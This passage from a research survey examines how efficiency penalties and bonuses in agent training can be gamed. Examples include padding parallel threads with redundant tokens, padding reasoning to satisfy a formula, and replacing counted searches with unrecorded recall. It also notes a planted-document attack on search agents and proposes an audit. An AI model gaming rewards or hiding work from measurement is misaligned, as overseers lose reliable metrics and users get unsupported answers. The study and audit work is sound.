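How much each safeguard contributes is unknown. Zhang notes that the public material on Kimi's training lacks the experiments and settings needed to reproduce the training, including the schedule for reducing the two bonuses.

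### A capped bonus for parallel reasoning

The same incentive arises when a single model splits its written reasoning into threads that run at the same time. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this on mathematics problems. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

reward = 1 + the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5 × (1 − longest path ÷ total tokens)

The longest path is the number of tokens the model must write one after another, counting only the longest thread when several run in parallel. The bonus is meant to shorten this path, but the model can also raise the bonus by increasing the total number of tokens. Suppose a solution takes 12,000 tokens in sequence and earns no bonus. If the model adds redundant threads totaling 8,000 tokens without lengthening the path, the ratio becomes 1 − 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.4. The solution then earns the full bonus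 of 0.2, although it takes just as long and uses two-thirds more tokens.

Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that their model did this. They credit the examples of sensible parallel reasoning on which they first trained it, a limit of 40,000 tokens per attempt, and the small, capped bonus. One of their comparisons is less reassuring. They usually subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, and they also tried a version that does. These are the results on the 2024 AIME:

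| Training | Right answers | Longest path | Total tokens | 1 − longest path ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread only | 78.3% | 19,400 | 19,400 | 0 |
| Threads, average subtracted | 79.9% | 16,900 | 21,100 | 0.20 |
| Threads, also divided by standard deviation | 74.8% | 18,700 | 30,100 | 0.38 |

Without the division, the model used 9% more tokens and had a path 13% shorter than the single-threaded model's, which is the tradeoff Lian and colleagues wanted. With the division, the rewarded ratio almost doubled, but the path became longer and accuracy fell. The ratio ended just below 0.4, the point where the bonus stops growing.

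Lian and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every answer is right, where the division used in normalisation cancels the bonus's small scale. They do not say whether the extra threads were redundant, but redundant threads would produce this pattern. Capping the bonus may therefore not be enough if normalisation then magnifies it.

In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. They used the same kind of capped bonus to reward a model for placing more of its reasoning in parallel branches. Before this training, the acceleration ratio, which is total tokens divided by tokens on the longest path, was 1.27, and the longest path averaged 14,100 tokens. In one run the ratio rose to 1.75, but the longest path grew to 16,600 tokens, so the model would have taken longer to answer than before, even with every branch running at once.

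Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.3%, and the additional attempts may have helped, so this need not be gaming. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same settings and added a penalty on the longest path, that path shortened to 13,200 tokens, accuracy was 78.0%, and the ratio was still 1.60. Penalizing the path's length directly removes the gain from adding tokens elsewhere, although it does not count those tokens either.

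### What separate contexts save

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, estimated how much an agent could save by keeping its sub-tasks apart. They took records of agents working on coding and document-search tasks and had a language model label which earlier steps each step depended on. They then recalculated token use and cost as if the agent had seen only those earlier steps. It would have used 8% fewer input tokens in the shortest sessions and 33% fewer in the longest. Cost would have fallen by less, 2% to 30%, partly because providers charge much less for text that the model has already read.

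These figures describe an ideal case. No sub-agents ran, so the estimate excludes briefs, summaries, and any lookups of details the summaries left out. Park and colleagues also tested a practical version, in which software periodically replaces older steps in a single context with a short record. On 100 coding tasks, the agent read 25% less stored context but took in 24% more new input, partly because it made 9% more tool calls to recover lost information. The average cost fell only from 2.02 to 1.90 cents per task.

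Peak context and total input can still both fall in real use. In one coding task, Park and colleagues combined this method with others that shorten the context. The final context shrank from 61,300 tokens to 16,300, and the total input over the run fell from 4.0 million tokens to 2.6 million. The agent solved the task in both runs.

### Sub-agents in coding tasks

Running sub-agents in parallel has so far increased token use in programming. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 tasks to three commercial coding agents, with sub-agents switched on and off. Token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with sub-agents, depending on the agent. The next table shows the task sets with the smallest programs (SWE-bench Verified) and the largest (LoopsBench).

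| Tasks | Agent | Solved without sub-agents | Solved with them | Tokens without (millions) | Tokens with (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Codex | 71.0% | 71.0% | 1.34 | 3.37 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code | 83.0% | 59.0% | 1.02 | 2.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi Code | 77.0% | 59.0% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| LoopsBench | Codex | 21.4% | 25.0% | 11.45 | 51.65 |
| LoopsBench | Claude Code | 7.1% | 21.4% | 15.52 | 21.73 |
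| LoopsBench | Kimi Code | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.29 | 41.49 |

Sub-agents helped most on the largest tasks, but the LoopsBench sample has only 28 such tasks, so Claude Code's improvement on them amounts to four tasks. When an agent solved a task both with and without sub-agents, it was faster with them in only 28% of cases.

Li and colleagues read the records of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled and found coordination failures in 650 of them. A third of the failures, the largest group, involved shared files and settings, such as one agent overwriting another's work. In other runs, agents repeated work. For example, Claude Code restarted a stalled sub-agent several times with the same brief, and each replacement read the source code again because it had none of the earlier findings.

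In one run, Kimi Code had to rebuild a command-line program called seqtk within 40 minutes. It divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two sub-agents had reported back when time ran out, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

These are failures of planning, and the study does not connect them with any training reward. But they show why counting parallel work and finished sub-tasks can mislead. In another run, Kimi Code started 17 sub-agents to investigate how a program behaved, but none to write its replacement. It waited for their reports and was still planning the code when time ran out, so the run passed none of the 785 tests. Such a run could score well on both of Kimi's bonuses and still earn nothing for the result.

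Delegation worked when the parts of the task were separate and the main agent used the sub-agents' results. On a task to rebuild a text-extraction library, eight Kimi Code sub-agents handled supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm. The rebuilt library passed every test after 468 seconds, compared with 734 seconds when the agent worked alone.

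## How to tell whether work has been saved or moved

A token count can fall by the same amount whether an agent has become more efficient, moved its work to an uncounted channel or stopped doing it. The next table compares the main cases by type of evidence. "Stated incentive" means researchers have argued that a reward favours the behaviour. "Measured change" means they saw the behaviour grow during training or differ between runs. "Causal test" means they changed the uncounted channel to see whether the results depended on it.

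| Study | Penalty or reward | Uncounted channel | Evidence | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidayan and colleagues | Penalty on the longest belief state | Parametric knowledge | Stated incentive | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Flat charge per search | Parametric knowledge | Measured change | Charge only for surplus searches |
| Lin and colleagues | Flat charge per search | Parametric knowledge | Measured change | Separate training of the decision to search |
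| Gan and colleagues | Bonus for an empty reasoning block | The answer | Measured change | Length cap for each question |
| Liu and Honavar | Accuracy in direct mode, no length penalty | The answer | Causal test | None |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Penalty on one problem's share of the reasoning | Reasoning about the other problem | Causal test, which found padding and no useful work | None |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Penalty on the whole response | Computation inside the layers | Measured change in what the reasoning reveals | None |
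| Sun and colleagues | Penalty on the main thread | Branches | Measured change, which the developers wanted | Penalty for straying from the sub-task |
| Lian and colleagues | Bonus for parallel reasoning | Extra threads | Measured change | No division by the standard deviation |

Evidence that work has moved is strongest when the moved work leaves text behind. A program can count branches or look for reasoning in an answer, but recalling a fact from the model's weights leaves no record. Tang, Lin and their colleagues could only infer such recall from missing searches and wrong answers. For ABBEL, even the number of searches is unpublished.

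Training an agent with and without a penalty can show that the penalty changed its behaviour, but a causal test is needed to show that the uncounted channel did any useful work. Liu and Honavar showed this in their models, although they trained without a length penalty. When they cancelled the shift towards reasoning in nine trained versions, an average of 54.5% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Baherwani and colleagues used a penalty and also tested the channel, and they found that their model had only gamed the formula.

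Most of the remedies either penalize use of the uncounted channel directly or reduce the incentive to use it. Gan and colleagues could cap the answer because its length is easy to measure. Nobody can penalize an agent for each fact it remembers, so Tang, Lin and their colleagues had to change how they rewarded searching.

### When only one of two activities has a price

A small model shows how much work to expect in the uncounted channel. Let s be the amount of searching an agent does and m the amount of recall from its weights. Suppose training pushes the agent towards the highest value of

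12s + 12m − s²/2 − m²/2 − σsm − ks

Both activities help, with diminishing returns. The charge k applies only to searching. The number σ, between 0 and 1, describes how well one activity substitutes for the other: at 0 they supply different facts, and near 1 they mostly supply the same ones. At the maximum, as long as both amounts are positive,

s = (12 − k − 12σ) ÷ (1 − σ²)

m = 12 − σs

For each unit of searching that the charge removes, the agent does σ more units of recall. When σ is 0.5 and there is no charge, the agent does 8 units of each. A charge of 3 cuts searching to 4 units and raises recall to 10. Searching, the counted activity, falls by 4 units, but total activity falls by only 2.

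The agent also responds more strongly to the charge when searching and recall are close substitutes. With σ at 0.9, a charge of only 1 cuts searching from 6.3 units to 1.1 and raises recall from 6.3 to 11.1. A penalty is therefore most likely to make the agent replace searching with recall on questions where it believes it already knows the answer.

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. How burdensome the work is depends on the employee's total effort, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. If schools pay teachers by test scores, for example, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

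Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the incentive for a measurable task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. By the same reasoning, a developer who cannot tell whether a memory agent's answers come from sources should penalize long notes only lightly, or not at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by weakening the incentives for competing tasks. A developer who wants more searching could therefore reward searches or reduce the penalty on the notes that searches produce. The developer could also split the work into two jobs, one for the easily measured tasks and one for the rest. Lidayan and colleagues suggest training one model to write belief states and another to choose actions, because the two tasks may interfere with each other. The developer could then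 penalise the length of the notes without directly penalising the model that decides whether to search.

Several assumptions in the economic model do not hold for trained agents. An employee understands the contract and chooses the best response to it, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent has already tried. The model therefore predicts the direction of the pressure, but not how quickly the agent will respond or how far it will go. Agents also do not dislike effort. In ABBEL's task, searching and recall compete instead because the agent has few steps and a second route to the same answer earns nothing extra.

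Other differences matter less. The employee in the model dislikes uncertain pay, which has no close counterpart in GRPO, but Holmstrom and Milgrom say their analysis does not depend on this. It is enough that the employer cannot observe the full benefit of the work. This condition holds for ABBEL if the developer wants answers based on current sources, because the reward depends only on whether the answers match the stored text.

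### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply similar reasoning to machines in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They consider a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. They prove that if the robot keeps improving its score until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes.

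One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. Suppose that none of the four amounts can fall below zero and that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The first two start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8, for a total of about 17.6. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. A developer who checked only the early stages would conclude that the goal was working.

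For a memory agent, the omitted attribute could be the use of sources. Many answers are impossible to get right without a search, so the pressure is towards the fewest searches that still produce right answers, rather than none. The theorem also assumes that more of any counted attribute always raises the score, but ABBEL's published formula gives no reward for shortening notes below 400 tokens. Training may also fall short of the optimum, as Lidayan and colleagues list only 260 training steps for question answering.

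Another theorem shows that the person's loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The number of searches cannot fall below zero, so this result has little bearing on ABBEL. The damage depends on how often the remembered answers are wrong and how serious the errors are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In one, the robot must leave the omitted attributes as they were, much as a step-matched penalty tries to keep length from affecting the number of searches. In the other, the person watches the results and changes the goal at regular intervals. This works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A developer using this remedy would check throughout training how the agent finds its answers, and adjust the penalty before the agent loses the habit of searching.

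### Peak, total and area

Token measures can reveal some kinds of moved work. Peak tokens describe only the largest step, so an agent can stay just below the peak for a long time without affecting the number. *LightThinker* (2025), which describes a model that compresses its reasoning as it goes, introduced a measure called dependency to address this. For each token the model writes, dependency counts the earlier tokens it can draw on, and then adds these counts together. On a graph of context length against tokens written, the result is the area under the curve. For one uncompressed call,

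area = input tokens × output tokens + (output tokens)² ÷ 2

The paper compares LightThinker with H2O, a method that discards less important tokens whenever the context reaches a fixed limit. With a model from the Qwen family, H2O had a lower average peak than LightThinker (972 tokens against 1,289). But H2O stayed near its limit while LightThinker reached its peak only briefly, so H2O had the larger area (4.4 million against 3.7 million), and it also took twice as long.

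The next table applies the three measures to an invented task. The instructions take 200 tokens, and each search returns 400. In the first version, the agent keeps the full history. It makes three searches and then answers, writing 50 tokens each time, so its four calls process 250, 700, 1,150 and 1,600 tokens, counting both input and output. In the second version, the agent replaces the history with 100 tokens of notes, which it rewrites after each of the first two searches. In the sub-agent version, the brief and the summary take 50 tokens each.

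| Trajectory | Peak tokens | Total tokens | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three searches, full history | 1,600 | 3,700 | 180,000 |
| Three searches, rewritten notes | 900 | 2,750 | 282,500 |
| Rewritten notes, two pointless searches added | 900 | 4,550 | 530,000 |
| Searches by a sub-agent, counting only the main agent | 350 | 600 | 27,500 |
| Searches by a sub-agent, counting every call | 1,650 | 4,500 | 217,500 |
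| No searches, answer from memory | 250 | 250 | 11,250 |

Rewriting the notes cuts the peak by 44% but increases the area by 57%, because the agent writes twice as much text. The pointless searches show up in the total and the area but not in the peak. All three measures leave out the sub-agent's work if the developer counts only the main context. All three are also lowest for the agent that looks nothing up, so no token measure can distinguish an efficient agent from one that guesses.

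The area can understate input because it counts input only in proportion to how much the model writes afterwards. An agent that reads a long document and writes one word adds little to the area, so a developer who pays for input also needs to know the total input.

Peak and area can also rank methods differently for real agents. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a simulated shopping site with two methods of limiting its context. Deleting old text gave an average peak of 990 tokens and an area of 810,000. Using the external database A-MEM raised the peak to 1,840 but reduced the area to 310,000. On single questions, A-MEM lowered both the peak and the area of a smaller model, but the model took 11.2 seconds per question instead of 2.3. Neither measure includes the time spent on the database.

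A large drop in peak context length can also leave the total number of tokens processed almost unchanged. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent to replace old steps with summaries and restore the full text when needed. An ordinary agent's context grew to 100,000 tokens within 60 rounds, while the trained agent's stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 even beyond 80. If the ordinary agent's context grew steadily from near zero, that agent processed about 3 million tokens over 60 rounds. At a constant 35,000 tokens, the trained agent would process 2.8 million over 80 rounds. The extra rounds may be worthwhile, since the trained agent was also more accurate, but most of the saving is in memory.

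### An audit for a memory agent

To find out where an agent's answers come from, a developer has to test the agent as well as count its tokens. The test needs agents trained with and without the length penalty from the same starting model, with several runs of each. It should compare them at the same stages of training, because the number of searches MEM1 made fell and then recovered without any penalty. Lidayan and colleagues have released ABBEL's code, so other researchers could run this test.

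The developer records how many searches each agent makes per question and how many repeat an earlier query. If the penalised agent makes as many useful searches as an unpenalised one, it has probably not replaced searching with recall. If it makes fewer, the remaining tests can show whether the drop matters.

Each agent then answers the same questions with search disabled. Suppose the unpenalised agent gets 70% right with search and 25% without, and the penalised agent gets 67% and 35%. Search adds 45 points for the unpenalised agent and 32 for the penalised one, although their scores with search are nearly equal. This would suggest that the penalised agent relies more on memory, but it wouldn't prove it, because an agent that knows an answer may still look it up. Both agents may also get better at recall as they train, as Tang and colleagues found, so comparing a single agent's scores before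 and after training is not enough.

For each right answer, a person or another language model checks whether the text retrieved in that attempt supports it. Searching for the answer's exact words isn't enough, because "yes" appears in many documents and some answers combine two facts. The check should also cover the belief state. In ABBEL, a note about a building in Tulsa led to the right answer about one in Manhattan, and checking only the final answer would have missed the error. Even when the retrieved text supports an answer, the agent may have remembered the fact and then found a document that confirmed it.

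To test whether an agent answers from retrieved documents or from memory, the developer can replace a fact in every document with a plausible false one, such as an invented name for the mayor of Paris. The test should use questions that the agent answers correctly without search, so that its memory and the documents disagree. If the agent gives the invented name, it relied on the documents, and if it gives the real name, it relied on memory. In ABBEL, the agent's notes, called the belief state, would also show where the altered fact was lost. If the notes contain the real name, the agent replaced the fact while writing them. If the notes contain the invented name but the answer does not, the agent ignored its notes.

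Published experiments have come close to this test, though without a length penalty. Lin and colleagues' attack with a planted document succeeded less often against the agent trained to search only when necessary than against the one that searched freely. Assuming the attack could work only after a search, it succeeded on about 95% of the questions for which each agent searched. The more selective agent therefore read the planted document less often but was no better at rejecting it. An audit should likewise report results both for all questions and for only those where the agent retrieved the altered text.

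Zou and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test by blanking out the patient's replies. It shows how much an agent depends on the information it gathers, but not what the agent uses instead.

**Compare attempts with equal numbers of searches.** This shows how much of the reduction in length comes from better note-taking. Suppose these are the average lengths of the longest belief state:

| Agent | Attempts with one search | Tokens after one search | Attempts with four searches | Tokens after four searches | Overall average |
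|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 20% | 100 | 80% | 300 | 260 |
| Penalised | 60% | 90 | 40% | 240 | 150 |

The overall average falls by 110 tokens. If the penalised agent had kept the original mix of short and long attempts, its average would have been 210 tokens, so shorter notes account for 50 of the 110 tokens and fewer searches for the other 60. Using the penalised agent's mix instead attributes 30 tokens to shorter notes and 80 to fewer searches. Either way, more than half of the apparent saving comes from searching less.

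Attempts with the same number of searches may still differ in difficulty, because agents tend to search more on hard questions. A cleaner comparison gives both agents the same recorded queries and results and has them write only the belief states, so any difference in length comes from how they write. To check that the shorter belief states are still good enough, the developer can have one fixed model use each agent's belief states to answer questions that it cannot answer from memory.

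Because ABBEL writes belief states and chooses searches in separate calls, a further test is possible. The penalised model could write the belief states while the unpenalised model chooses the searches, and then they could swap roles. If the number of searches falls only when the penalised model chooses them, training has changed its decisions about searching. If the number also falls when that model only writes the belief states, the belief states are leading the other model to stop early, perhaps because they no longer list the open questions.

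The next table shows the results to expect if the penalty has had only one effect:

| Measurement, compared with the unpenalised agent | Same work, shorter notes | Recall replaces searching | Agent drops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Same | Similar | Lower |
| Useful searches | Same | Fewer | Fewer |
| Points added by search | Same | Fewer | Fewer |
| Share of right answers with support | Same | Lower | Similar |
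| Answers that follow altered documents | Same | Fewer | Fewer |
| Notes written from identical search results | Shorter | Same | Same |

A real penalty will probably have several of these effects at once, and the mixture may differ between questions. Testing each agent on more questions makes its results more precise but does not show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour. With three runs per agent, as in ABBEL's experiments, an audit could detect a large shift to memory but might miss a small one.
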